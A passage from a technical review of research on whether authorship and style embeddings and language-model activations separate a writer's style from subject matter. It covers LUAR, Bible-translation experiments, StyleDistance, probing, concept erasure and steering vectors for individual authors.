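| Reddit | 0.263, 0.026 | 0.043, 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266, 0.025 | 0.165, 0.069 |

Paraphrasing cut LUAR's score by about 90% on Reddit and Amazon, so LUAR must depend heavily on wording there. It kept over 40% of its score on fan fiction, where characters and settings may have survived the paraphrase.

These results are weaker evidence that LUAR ignores content. A paraphrase replaces the author's style with the paraphrasing program's, so it adds a misleading clue as well as removing a useful one. LUAR could fail for that reason even if its vectors still encoded the subject matter. LUAR can also do well by using subject matter when each journalist has a regular beat, as the Reuters articles that an AI assistant rewrote illustrate.

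The third test used LUAR for tasks it had not been trained on. It was better than SentenceBERT at grouping texts by broad style, such as Shakespeare, song lyrics and tweets, but worse at grouping news articles by topic. Training LUAR on more Reddit users made it better at recognising individuals but worse at recognising broad styles, so the two tasks evidently require different things of an embedding.

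Wang and colleagues concluded that LUAR's success is largely due to style. That is reasonable, as long as it isn't taken to mean that content plays no part. They doubted that style and content could be completely separated, and argued that subject matter can be a legitimate clue to an author who discusses only a few topics.

### The Bible translation experiment

Reddit conversations control the subject only roughly. Parallel translations do so much more precisely, because every translator has to express the same passage. In *Style or Content?*, Liu and colleagues used English Bible translations to vary how much a network could learn from content. They trained RoBERTa to identify which translation a five-verse passage came from, and described the overlap in content between the translations with this measure:

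$$\alpha=1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

$S$ is the translation and $C$ is the passage. $H(S)$ is our uncertainty about the translation before we know the passage, which is 1 bit for two equally common translations. $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears when we learn the passage, and $\alpha$ is the share that remains. It is 0 when the passage determines the translation, and 1 when every passage appears in every translation, so knowing the passage doesn't help identify the translation.

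Suppose two translations contribute ten passages each, with four passages shared and six unique to each translation. For 12 of the 20 texts, the passage identifies the translation. For the other eight, both translations are equally likely. Knowing the passage therefore removes 12/20, or 0.6, of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so $\alpha=1-0.6=0.4$.

Liu and colleagues trained networks at six levels of overlap and tested each network at all six. These are some of the results for two translations, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

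| Overlap in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 94.9% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 84.2% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| α = 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |

The network trained with no shared passages scored 94.9% under matching conditions but 55.3% when the passage no longer helped. The network trained at $\alpha=1$ scored between 85.9% and 88.6% in all six tests. The first network would have scored higher on an ordinary test at $\alpha=0$, even though it had learned much less about how the translations differ.

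Learning the content helped even though the test passages didn't appear in training, probably because of how Liu and colleagues divided the passages. They went in sequence when assigning those that appeared in only one translation, so one translation may have supplied more of the earlier books and the other more of the later ones. A network could then learn to associate Moses with one translation and Paul with the other. The measure $\alpha$ doesn't capture such similarities between passages, because it treats any two as either the same or different.

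Liu and colleagues also used linear transformations to search the frozen networks for content. The search found the right passage more than 70% of the time for networks trained at $\alpha=0$, but less than 10% for those trained at $\alpha=1$. Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap increased, and the same pattern appeared with translations the networks hadn't seen in training.

All the networks started with plenty of content, since RoBERTa had already learned to represent it. Training at $\alpha=1$ gradually removed it, and after 20 passes through the data the search was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% at $\alpha=0$. Training therefore tends to keep content only when it helps with the task, though a linear search could have missed some of what remained.

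The advantage of shared passages also held for three, four and five translations. With five, where chance accuracy is 20%, the network trained at $\alpha=0$ fell from 96.0% to 52.1%, while the one trained at $\alpha=1$ scored between 76.2% and 81.2%.

This is the clearest evidence that a network can learn a difference in style while losing most information about content. But a translator can't choose to tell a different story, and Liu and colleagues had left out translations that were too similar or too easy to distinguish. Dana chooses what to write about as well as how to word it, and no dataset contains the same millions of messages worded by every Reddit user. The networks also had to recognise only two to five translations that they had trained on, whereas a style embedding has to work for people whose writing wasn't in its training data.

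### Artificial pairs

A language model can write the same content in different styles when real authors don't. For *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, in which one sentence had a particular stylistic feature and the other had less of it or none. They collected 100 pairs for each of 40 features, including contractions, long words and the active voice.

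They then combined the sentences in groups of three. For the active voice, the anchor might be "The fire destroyed the bakery," and the matching example "Frost killed the roses." The non-matching example might be "The bakery was destroyed by the fire." Training reduces this loss, where $d$ is the distance between two vectors:

$$L=\max\left(0,\;d(\text{anchor},\text{match})^2-d(\text{anchor},\text{non-match})^2+0.1\right)$$

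An embedding based on meaning places the two bakery sentences close together. If the squared distance from the anchor is 0.2 to the other bakery sentence and 0.5 to the frost sentence, the loss is 0.4. The loss reaches zero only when the frost sentence is clearly closer to the anchor. In half of the groups, the non-matching sentence had different content from the anchor, so the network couldn't succeed just by separating paraphrases.

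Averaged over five features, StyleDistance passed the style-or-content test 29% of the time, and a version trained only on artificial sentences passed 31%. The embedding from Wegmann and colleagues passed 22% of the time and LUAR 3%. The Wegmann embedding had earlier scored 42%, but that average depended mostly on formality and complexity. The new average gives every feature equal weight, including contractions and emoji, on which the embedding did badly.

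Some of the gain extended to features that the network hadn't trained on. When Patel and colleagues removed the five tested features and related ones from the training data, the artificial-only version still passed 18% of the time, keeping half of its original improvement over untrained RoBERTa. The network had therefore learned something more general than a list of 40 features.

The artificial pairs make the training more precise, but Patel and colleagues still had to decide which differences count as style. Their list of style features includes positive sentiment, humour and sarcasm, and they acknowledge that some of these features blur the line between style and content. In a review, for instance, positive sentiment is part of what the reviewer claims.

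### Rebuilding a text from its paraphrase

Another method avoids a list of features by treating style as whatever a paraphrase changes. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) trained a separate model for each style to turn paraphrases back into the original sentences. *TinyStyler* (2024) used one model for all styles and gave it a style vector along with the paraphrase. The vector came from Wegmann and colleagues' embedding because the method needed to represent style with as little content as possible.

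Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, used this task to train the style vector itself:

1. Ask a language model to paraphrase a Reddit post.
2. Compute a meaning vector for the original post with a network that stays fixed during training.
3. Compute a style vector for the original post with a network that training can change.
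4. Give a second language model the paraphrase and both vectors, and train it to reproduce the original post.

The paraphrase and the meaning vector already supply most of the content, so the style vector is most useful if it supplies what they lack, such as the writer's habit of leaving out capital letters. The training loss doesn't use author names, so it doesn't directly reward the network for learning which authors favor which subjects.

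However, nothing stops the style vector from storing content. Storing a name or number that the paraphrase loses helps reproduce the post, just as storing the "rather" in "rather burnt" does. The meaning vector may also miss some of these details, because a single vector can't hold everything in a post.

Given five examples of a language model's writing, the resulting embedding scored 96 on a measure of detecting AI-generated text with few false alarms, compared with 89 for the best version of LUAR. Its creators also found it competitive at authorship verification. These results show that it learned useful differences in writing, but they don't measure how much content the style vector contains.

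### Separate encoders for style and content

Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, built the separation into the network, with a style encoder that produces one vector and a content encoder that produces another. A generator then has to rebuild the text from both vectors. It also has to judge whether two style vectors come from the same author and whether two content vectors express the same content, and explain each answer in words.

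The training examples included texts by one author on different topics and texts by different authors on similar topics. This discourages the style encoder from relying on subject matter. The network also assumes that the two vectors are independent once the document $d$ is known:

$$q(z_s,z_c\mid d)=q(z_s\mid d)\,q(z_c\mid d)$$

Here $z_s$ is the style vector and $z_c$ is the content vector. The equation only means that, for a given document, random variation in one vector doesn't depend on random variation in the other. Both vectors can still contain the document's topic.

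Man and colleagues' system reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.473 on the HIATUS collections, compared with 0.292 for LUAR and 0.101 for Wegmann and colleagues' embedding. The style encoder scored 0.412 before the researchers added the second encoder, so much of the lead came from a larger language model and more varied training data.

In a fairer comparison, Man and colleagues replaced the two encoders with one and kept the rest of the system. The score fell from 0.473 to 0.445, and the share of searches with the right author in the first eight results fell from 72.2% to 58.3%. Separate encoders therefore seem to help. But the researchers tested only how well the system identified authors and AI-generated text. They didn't check the style vector for content, so the improvement could have come from better training rather than a cleaner separation.

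One of the system's explanations gives a reason to check. The system attributed two recipe reviews to the same person partly because both contained "make this again" and a note beginning "Made for". These personal habits are probably good evidence when comparing two recipe reviews, but they would be little use for recognising the same person in an email about a broken boiler.

### LUAR and content-controlled embeddings compared

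The STEB benchmark tested 40 embeddings and similar methods on the same tasks. This table includes one version of LUAR, the embedding from Wegmann and colleagues, and some other methods for comparison. The author retrieval column gives the mean reciprocal rank when searching for a person's other writing. The decoy test resembles the choice between messages about bread and keys. The last two columns give the AUC for authorship verification.

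| Method | Author retrieval | Decoy test | Verification, topic helps | Verification, topic doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.776 | 10.6% | 0.866 | 0.612 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 0.459 | 32.3% | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| StyleDistance | 0.496 | 44.2% | 0.755 | 0.622 |
| An embedding for meaning (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 0.490 | 5.1% | 0.874 | 0.443 |
| Function-word counts | 0.431 | 9.5% | 0.684 | 0.523 |

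LUAR was much better than the content-controlled embeddings at finding authors but much worse at ignoring the decoy, and no method did well at both. When Rivera Soto and colleagues excluded datasets that StyleDistance had been trained on, its lead over Wegmann and colleagues' embedding on the decoy test shrank to about two percentage points.

An embedding designed for meaning found authors slightly better than Wegmann and colleagues' embedding did, so matching subject matter must help with the retrieval task. A content-controlled embedding will therefore do worse on it even if style and content are perfectly separable, and its lower score doesn't show that a network must represent content to recognise authors well. LUAR's large lead over the meaning embedding does suggest that LUAR has learned a lot besides subject matter.

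The decoy test has the opposite problem. Function-word counts contain much less information about a text's subject than a meaning embedding does, yet they passed only 9.5% of the time, less often than LUAR. A paraphrase often keeps many of the original function words, so the two texts can have similar counts. GPT-2 XL, a language model with no style training, scored 29.1%, almost as high as Wegmann and colleagues' embedding. The decoy test therefore doesn't directly measure how much content an embedding contains.

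The two tasks also involve different kinds of style. The decoy test mostly concerns broad attributes such as formality and the use of contractions, while author retrieval requires finer distinctions between individuals. Training LUAR on more users improved its author retrieval but made it worse at capturing broad styles, so some of the trade-off may be between these two kinds of style rather than between style and content.

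Wegmann and colleagues also trained on far less data, using 210,000 groups of three posts compared with LUAR's hundreds of millions of comments. Their own experiment better shows the effect of controlling content, because the training groups differed only in the third post. Controlling content lowered the AUC by 0.08 when subject matter could help and raised it by 0.11 when subject matter was least useful.

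The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Topic doesn't help there, yet Wegmann and colleagues' embedding did better than LUAR despite its much smaller training set. If recognising authors required the content that these methods discourage, controlling content should have done harm even there. An AUC of 0.656 is still poor, perhaps because some evidence of authorship can't be separated from content, or because the passages were too short or the training too limited.

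So the trade-off is better evidence that the training and tests were flawed than that style and content are inseparable. A fairer experiment would train two large embeddings on the same authors, one with content control and one without. It would test both on writing by people who had all covered the same subjects, as the 21 students did, and then check both sets of vectors for content. Man and colleagues' system would also be worth checking, since it improved author retrieval by trying to separate style from content.

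## What model activations show about author, topic and style

Researchers produce style embeddings by training networks to compare authors or styles. An ordinary language model is trained only to predict the next word, but a writer's habits affect what that word is, so the model may represent style anyway.

A language model splits a text into tokens and turns each token into a vector. Each layer in turn adjusts every vector using information from other tokens. These vectors are the model's activations. Researchers often average them over a passage to get one vector for it.

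The usual tool for finding out what activations contain is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose the weights that best predict a property, such as the author, on one set of texts, then test the probe on other texts.

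A successful probe shows that information about the author can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model stores it apart from content. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 2 for posts about films and −2 for posts about cooking. The second is 1 if the writer often uses "which" and −1 otherwise. Dana often uses "which" and Ben doesn't, so Dana's film reviews are at (2, 1) and Ben's recipes are at (−2, −1). A probe with weights of 2 and 1 gives the reviews a score of 5 and the recipes −5, so it identifies both authors correctly. But a recipe by Dana is at (−2, 1) and scores −3, so the probe attributes it to Ben.

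A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the model's output.

### How far topic and style move the vectors

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, measured whether topic or style makes more difference to a text's vector. They started with 73 texts from each of two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports many events in one vivid, ironic style. GPT-4o then rewrote each set to produce the missing combinations:

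| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau's story, rewritten in Fénéon's style | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon's reports, rewritten in Queneau's styles |

They did this in French and English, and computed vectors with 12 embedding models. They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions and measured how far the texts in each group lay from the group's centre.

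Varying the topic spread the vectors further apart in 46 of 48 comparisons, and varying the style did so in 37. In a direct comparison of the originals, Fénéon's topics spread the vectors more than Queneau's styles did for 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 in English. Queneau's styles differ from one another far more than the styles of two ordinary newspaper columnists do, so the effect of topic probably exceeds that of authorial style by even more.

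All the exceptions for style involved the bus story. Varying its style increased the spread for eight models in French but only five in English. Perhaps GPT-4o imitated Fénéon unevenly, so the "one style" versions still varied. Icard and colleagues suggest that translation may also have weakened some stylistic differences in English.

These results help explain why general-purpose embeddings tend to match texts by subject, but they don't show that style and topic are mixed. In the two-number example, topic and the writer's habit each have their own number, yet changing the topic moves a text twice as far as changing the habit. The experiment also used embedding models' final vectors, so it provides no evidence about the models' internal layers.

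### Literary style and memorised novels

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained language models to identify the author of a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. The sentences came from 81 novels by 27 authors, and the researchers kept one novel by each author out of training. Llama-3 8B did best, identifying the author of about 61% of all test sentences, compared with 4% for guessing. Every model did worse on the novels it had not trained on, so some of what the models learned was specific to individual books.

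To find out which cues mattered, Hicke and Mimno altered the test sentences from those unseen novels. They did the same with models trained to recognise five genres, such as horror and science fiction. Shuffling the words and hiding common words reduced performance most on both tasks, so word order and common words are evidence of genre as well as author. Pronouns were especially important to another model, Flan-T5 XL, for both author and genre. Removing punctuation or capital letters made authors slightly harder to identify but hardly affected genre, which fits the earlier evidence that punctuation habits differ from person to person.

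Rarer words also mattered. Hiding random words lowered Llama's accuracy by about 8% more than hiding the same number of common words. All these effects may be partly due to unfamiliar input, though, because the models had trained only on normal sentences.

A bigger problem is that Llama's original training text probably included many of the novels, so keeping a novel out of the later training on authorship doesn't make it new to the model. Before that later training, Llama could already name the author of 33% of the test sentences, and of 88% of those by Charles Dickens. Afterward, its accuracy on Dickens fell to 44%, or 134 sentences, and it had attributed 133 of these correctly before the training. Hicke and Mimno treat the original model's correct answers as memorized, though characters' names or a famous writer's distinctive style could also explain some of them.

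Flan-T5 XL provides cleaner evidence because it attributed only one sentence correctly before training. It was also the only model whose internal values Hicke and Mimno examined, since the compressed version of Llama they used did not expose them. Wang's survey inaccurately describes the whole investigation as a probe of Llama.

A model gives "deck" a different vector in a sentence about ships than in one about playing cards, so the average of an author's vectors for "deck" reflects how that author uses the word. Flan-T5 XL was better at recognising authors whose word vectors were further from the average for all authors, with a moderately strong correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and similarity to that average. It also did better when an author's test sentences resembled their training sentences, where the correlation was also moderately strong, at 0.66.

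Hicke and Mimno conclude that how authors use words helps identify them, in addition to which words they choose. Their measure doesn't fully separate usage from word choice, because it gave a similarity of zero to any word an author never used. It also doesn't separate style from content, since a novelist who writes about the sea will mostly use "deck" in its nautical sense. They found no similar correlations for genre, but with only five genres they had little chance of detecting any.

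Knowing who works on a subject can also look like recognising style. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name an author of each of 34 recent papers on computational linguistics. It succeeded for 12% of the papers given only five topic keywords, 53% given the title and abstract, and 76% given the main text. Some of the improvement may come from style, but the main text also gives much more detail about the subject than the abstract does.

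### Readable features that don't identify authors

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether information that can be read from a network's activations is useful. Given a passage, three networks had to find others by the same team of academic authors, and the wrong answers used in training came from the same discipline. The networks started from the same language model and trained on the same data, but differed in how they compared two passages.

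One used mean pooling, which averages the token vectors in each passage and compares the averages. Another used late interaction, which compares tokens individually. For each token in passage $a$, it finds the most similar token in passage $p$, then adds up the similarities:

$$s(a,p)=\sum_i\max_j\cos(h_i^a,h_j^p)$$

Suppose passage $a$ has two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Passage $p$ has the same two vectors, while both tokens in passage $q$ have the vector (0.5, 0.5). All three passages have the same average vector, so mean pooling gives $p$ and $q$ the same score against $a$. Late interaction gives $p$ a score of 2 and $q$ a score of about 1.41.

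The remaining network applied late interaction to pairs of neighbouring tokens. For comparison, Kulumba and colleagues included E5, a general-purpose embedding model that had never been trained on authorship. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict features such as average word length and the frequency of "the". The last two columns show the share of a feature's variation that the best probe could predict, where 1 is perfect.

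| Network | Right passages found in the top 20 | Probe for word length | Probe for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.575 | 0.496 |
| Late interaction | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.496 |
| Late interaction, pairs of tokens | 0.497 | 0.579 | 0.496 |
| E5 | 0.167 | 0.576 | 0.496 |

The probes for features such as function words and word length did almost equally well on all four networks, with nearly the same pattern across layers. Training on authorship had evidently not made these features easier to detect. Yet the best network found four times as many of the right passages as the one with mean pooling, which found fewer than E5 despite being trained on authorship. So these probes can succeed even if the network is not good at recognising authors.

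However, the probes predicted at most 58% of the variation in any feature, and none was designed to predict the author. They also used averaged vectors, so they couldn't detect differences between individual tokens that late interaction might use. Some of their success may reflect subject matter, because the frequency of words such as "we" varies by academic discipline.

Kulumba and colleagues also looked for the layer at which each network uses evidence of authorship. They ran a passage by the wrong team through the network, replaced its activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right team, and then ran the remaining layers. By their measure, the important layer was the 10th with mean pooling and the 15th or 16th with late interaction. The result is hard to interpret. If the score depends only on the final layer, replacing all the activations at any earlier layer should produce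 exactly the right team's score, but the reported scores often stayed near or below chance until the later layers. The experiment may therefore have replaced only some of the activations.

A smaller test of 48 cases addresses topic more directly, because the right passage came from a different discipline than the questioned passage, while the wrong one came from the same discipline. Late interaction preferred the right passage in 46 cases and mean pooling did so in 42, so both methods could usually match passages from the same team despite the change of discipline. However, the passages came from only ten teams, and a team may describe the same project in papers for two disciplines.

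### The main axes of variation for one prompt

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked for style in activations without using any labelled examples. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate 30 responses to the same prompt.
2. Average each response's activations at the second-to-last layer, which gives 30 vectors.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the two axes along which these vectors vary most.
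4. Shift the model's activations in each direction along an axis while it writes a response.
5. Ask another language model to name the main stylistic difference between the two resulting texts in one word.

If $h_i$ is the vector for response $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average of all 30, the first axis is the direction $v$, of length 1, that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{30}\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

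For each of 20 prompts, people listed the aspects of style they would like to control. Of the axes found in Qwen3.5-4B's activations, 72.8% had a label that matched something on these lists. The figure for DeepSeek-7B-Chat was only 35.3%, because its main axes mostly reflected structure and formatting. Applying the same analysis to embeddings of the responses instead of activations gave 38.4%. Style therefore seems prominent in Qwen's activations, though the matching was generous enough that "snarkiness" could count as a match for "sarcasm".

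Keeping the prompt fixed limits how much the content can vary. If all 30 responses explain why bread rises, none of the axes can reflect the difference between bread and films. But Mallavarapu and Gu found separate axes for each prompt, so they haven't shown that an axis that measures formality in explanations of bread would also measure it in film reviews.

Responses to the same prompt can still differ in content, such as the facts they mention or the stories they tell. The instructions for labelling the axes forbade naming the subject matter, so an axis that mostly reflected content would still have received a style label. Mallavarapu and Gu also did not control for length or formatting. Their axes concern attribute style, such as formality, so they provide little evidence about whether activations can identify individual authors.

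### Removing topic from the activations

A stronger test of separation would remove the information that predicts topic from the activations and check whether the author is still readable on a new topic. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 that predicts topic, this formula removes it from an activation vector $h$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

Whether removing $u$ preserves the evidence of authorship depends on the texts used to find it. With only Dana's film reviews at (2, 1) and Ben's recipes at (−2, −1), the same direction separates the topics and the authors. Removing it moves both sets of texts to (0, 0), so they no longer differ by topic or author. If both people write about both topics, the average film post differs from the average cooking post only in the first number. Removing that number leaves 1 for Dana and −1 for Ben, whatever they write about.

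A full test would need many people who had all written about the same topics, as the 21 students did. Researchers could use some of these people to find the topic directions, then remove those directions from everyone's activations. They would then train a probe to recognise the remaining people on some topics and test it on another. They could also remove the same number of random directions to measure how much accuracy falls just because the vectors contain less information.

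No published study appears to have done this for authorship. In a related fan-fiction experiment, Bischoff and colleagues trained a network to identify the author while making the fandom harder to detect. Wang searched in September 2026 for other authorship studies that used this kind of training and found none.

Other studies have developed parts of the test. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) compares a probe's performance on the topic it was trained on with its performance on other topics, in tasks such as identifying idioms. A large gap suggests that the probe relies on topic. *LEACE* (2023) removes a property from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible.

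*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a text's language or source from document embeddings. In summaries of Swiss court cases, the main axis of variation separated German from French before removal, and the two languages overlapped afterwards. LEACE was more useful when the unwanted property accounted for more of the variation. It may therefore be useful for removing topic, which usually spread the vectors more than style did in the experiment with Queneau and Fénéon.

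If researchers could still identify authors on new topics after removing the topic directions from the activations, the authors' habits would have to be at least partly separate from those directions. A failure would be harder to interpret, because removing the topic directions might also remove some of an author's style. For example, a direction that separates recipes from film reviews may reflect the short commands in recipes as well as the word "oven".

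Researchers would also need to check that the topic had been removed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a case in which a classifier could still predict the targeted property 84.5% of the time after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before and 50% for guessing. The classifier must have been nonlinear, since LEACE blocks linear ones. Two nonlinear removal methods reduced the figure to about 54%, but they also lowered accuracy by about two points on the information the researchers wanted to keep.

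The choice of removal method can matter even for linear information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared two methods for removing information about correctness from language models' activations. For Llama-3B, one method reduced the AUC from 0.94 to 0.48, about the same as guessing, while the other left it at 0.73 after 32 rounds. If topic information were removed incompletely, an author probe that still worked might be relying on what was left.

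## Whether a style direction works regardless of what is being said

Researchers can read a model's activations with a probe, and they can also change them by adding a style direction while the model generates text. If the direction is independent of content, adding the same vector should make a film review, a recipe and a complaint about a boiler sound more like Dana without changing their meaning.

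### Computing a direction and adding it

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, computed style directions by subtraction. They ran labelled texts through Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and averaged its activations over all the texts in one style. They then subtracted the average for the other styles:

$$v_s=\bar h_s-\bar h_{\text{other}}$$

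When the model answered a new prompt, they added this vector to its activations $h$ at three layers near the middle of the network:

$$h'=h+\lambda v_s$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. If it is too high, the text breaks down. One description of a fictional character, steered towards sadness, just repeated the word "sadly".

As measured by automatic classifiers, the method changed the sentiment and emotion of answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of art. It hardly affected answers to factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, which leave little room for sentiment or emotion.

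One direction came from Yelp restaurant reviews and was meant to make answers more positive. When the researchers added it and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described a delicious breakfast, home-made meals and a variety of flavours. The positive and negative reviews were all about restaurants, so subtracting one set from the other should have removed food in general. Perhaps happy customers write more about the food and unhappy ones about the service, so the two sets differed in content as well as sentiment. Or perhaps the model represents approval of a restaurant partly as enjoyment of food, so that style and content interact.

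Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, applied the idea to individual users and matched the content more closely. In one task, they took articles for which a user had written headlines and asked GPT-3.5 to write its own headline for each article, without any information about the user. They subtracted the activations for the generic headline from those for the user's, and averaged the results over the user's $n$ past texts:

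$$v_u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the article, $y_i$ is the user's headline and $\hat y_i$ is the generic one.

One user wrote about child safety, often under headlines that named a topic and then offered tips after a colon. The tokens that best matched this user's direction included the colon, "for" and the end of "Tips". With the direction added, the model wrote the headline "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents" for an article on internet safety. The colon is a matter of style, but the offer of tips also describes the article's content.

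Steering increased the overlap with users' real wording by 12.8% for tweets but by only 0.2% for scientific abstracts. This measure also counts shared subject words, so it can't show how much of the gain was due to style.

Later work often assumes that subtraction removes content. *SteerX* (2025) describes a user's direction as independent of task content, and *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) assumes that subtraction removes the content the texts share. Yet the second paper computes a separate direction for each cluster of a user's examples, which would be largely unnecessary if one direction suited everything the user wrote. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that simple subtraction may separate style from content imperfectly.

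### What subtraction leaves behind

To see what subtraction can and can't remove, we can write the activation for a text with style $s$ and content $c$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h(s,c)=a_s+b_c+g_{s,c}$$

The term $a_s$ depends only on style, $b_c$ only on content, and the interaction $g_{s,c}$ on the combination of the two. For example, Dana might make long, comic asides in film reviews but write dry, precise recipes, so the effect of Dana's style would depend on the subject.

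The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real models. The first number in each pair mostly reflects the topic and the second mostly reflects the writer's habits.

| Text | Content part | Style part | Interaction | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral film review | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Dana's film review | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
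| Neutral recipe | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Dana's recipe | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) | (−3, 1) |

If researchers subtract the neutral recipe from Dana's film review, they get (5, 3), and 4 of the 5 comes from the difference between films and cooking. Adding this vector to a text would push it towards films as well as Dana's style.

If they subtract the neutral film review instead, the content parts cancel and the result is (1, 3), which still includes the interaction. Doing the same with the recipes gives (−1, 1), so the same person has two different directions even when the content is matched. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.45, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

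The direction from film reviews would also work badly on recipes. Adding (1, 3) to the neutral recipe gives (−1, 3), but Dana's recipe is at (−3, 1). Averaging the two matched directions gives (0, 2), which is the style part alone, because the interactions happen to cancel. Adding this average to the neutral recipe gives (−2, 2), which is closer to Dana's recipe but still not right. Collecting texts on more topics can therefore help isolate the style part, but no single vector can reproduce a habit that changes with the topic.

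Any set of activations fits this equation, so the fit is no evidence that models separate style from content. Separation depends on the size of the interaction. If the interaction were zero, both matched directions would be (0, 2), and each would move texts on the other topic to the right place. The effect on the model's wording could still differ between topics, because later layers process the added vector together with the rest of the activations.

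In practice, the content parts may not cancel completely either, because a user's headline and a generic headline for the same article can make different claims. Few datasets match content as closely as parallel Bible translations do.

A claim that a style direction is independent of content could mean any of these things, and each needs its own test:

1. Same direction: directions computed from one author's texts on different topics are much more alike than directions for different authors.
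2. Same effect: a direction computed from some topics has the same effect on the style of texts about others.
3. Same meaning: adding the direction doesn't change the message.

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a "joy" direction that made every answer more cheerful by adding good news would have the same effect on every topic but change each answer's meaning.

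### Steering towards 203 scientific authors

Scientific abstracts are a hard case for separating style from content, because they follow strict conventions and researchers tend to write about their own subjects. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 203 authors of papers on artificial intelligence and machine learning. They used only papers from 2022 or earlier to ensure that people had written the abstracts.

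The researchers had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, outline each paper and then write an abstract from the outline in its default style. For each author, they subtracted Qwen's activations on these neutral abstracts from its activations on the author's own abstracts of the same papers. They averaged the differences over three papers, then added this average to Qwen's activations while it wrote an abstract for another paper by that author.

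They judged the results with an author classifier, which compared each abstract with other abstracts by the 203 authors. Guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time. They also tested 328 authors whose work neither the models nor the classifier had trained on. These are some of the results:

| Abstracts | Right author, 203 authors | Right author, 328 new authors |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, from the outline only | 31.0% | 22.9% |
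| Prompt includes three examples | 28.1% | 18.3% |
| Steering, vector from subtraction | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Steering, vector from a trained network | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Fine-tuned model that reads the examples | 49.8% | 37.5% |
| The author's own abstract | 53.2% | 41.5% |

The classifier identified the right author for 53.2% of the real abstracts and 31.0% of the neutral ones, which Qwen had written from the outlines alone. It must therefore be able to achieve most of its accuracy without the author's style. Even the 31.0% may not come purely from content, because an outline can preserve some of the author's favourite terms.

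Steering raised the score from 31.0% to about 35%, a gain of seven or eight abstracts out of 203, and closed about a sixth of the gap between neutral and real abstracts. A gain that small could be due to chance, but the new authors' results also improved, by 11 and 18 abstracts out of 328.

Fine-tuning brought the score much closer to that of real abstracts but greatly reduced quality. When another language model compared generated abstracts with real ones, it chose the neutral abstracts 97.9% of the time, those steered with the vector from subtraction 94.3% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's only 38.1% of the time. The fine-tuned model's abstracts were often repetitive. Fine-tuning also let the model copy phrases from the three examples, which steering could not do directly.

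Popp and colleagues also compared their matched contrast with Konen and colleagues' method, which subtracts the average for other authors. On a separate set of 203 abstracts, matching the content improved accuracy from 34.0% to 36.0% at one group of layers and from 31.0% to 35.0% at another. These gains of four and eight abstracts are in the direction expected if matching removes content from the vector, but they are too small to be strong evidence. The comparison may also underestimate the benefit of matching, because a vector that still contains an author's usual subjects could score higher if the classifier relies partly on subject matter.

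### A shift towards human writing

Each direction in this experiment points from Qwen's writing towards a human author's, so it contains whatever distinguishes human abstracts from Qwen's in general, as well as anything specific to the author. Adding it might make an abstract more recognisable just because the classifier was trained on human abstracts.

Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a control to test whether the gain came from the author's personal style. They could have steered towards a different author, or used the average direction for all authors, and checked whether the right author's score rose just as much. If it did, the gain would not be evidence of personal style.

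Zhang and colleagues' evidence has the same problem. Their probes distinguished a user's real texts from generic responses with an AUC above 0.85 at every layer. But the generic responses all came from a language model, so the probes may have learned to detect machine writing rather than the user's style.

### Writing up another author's paper

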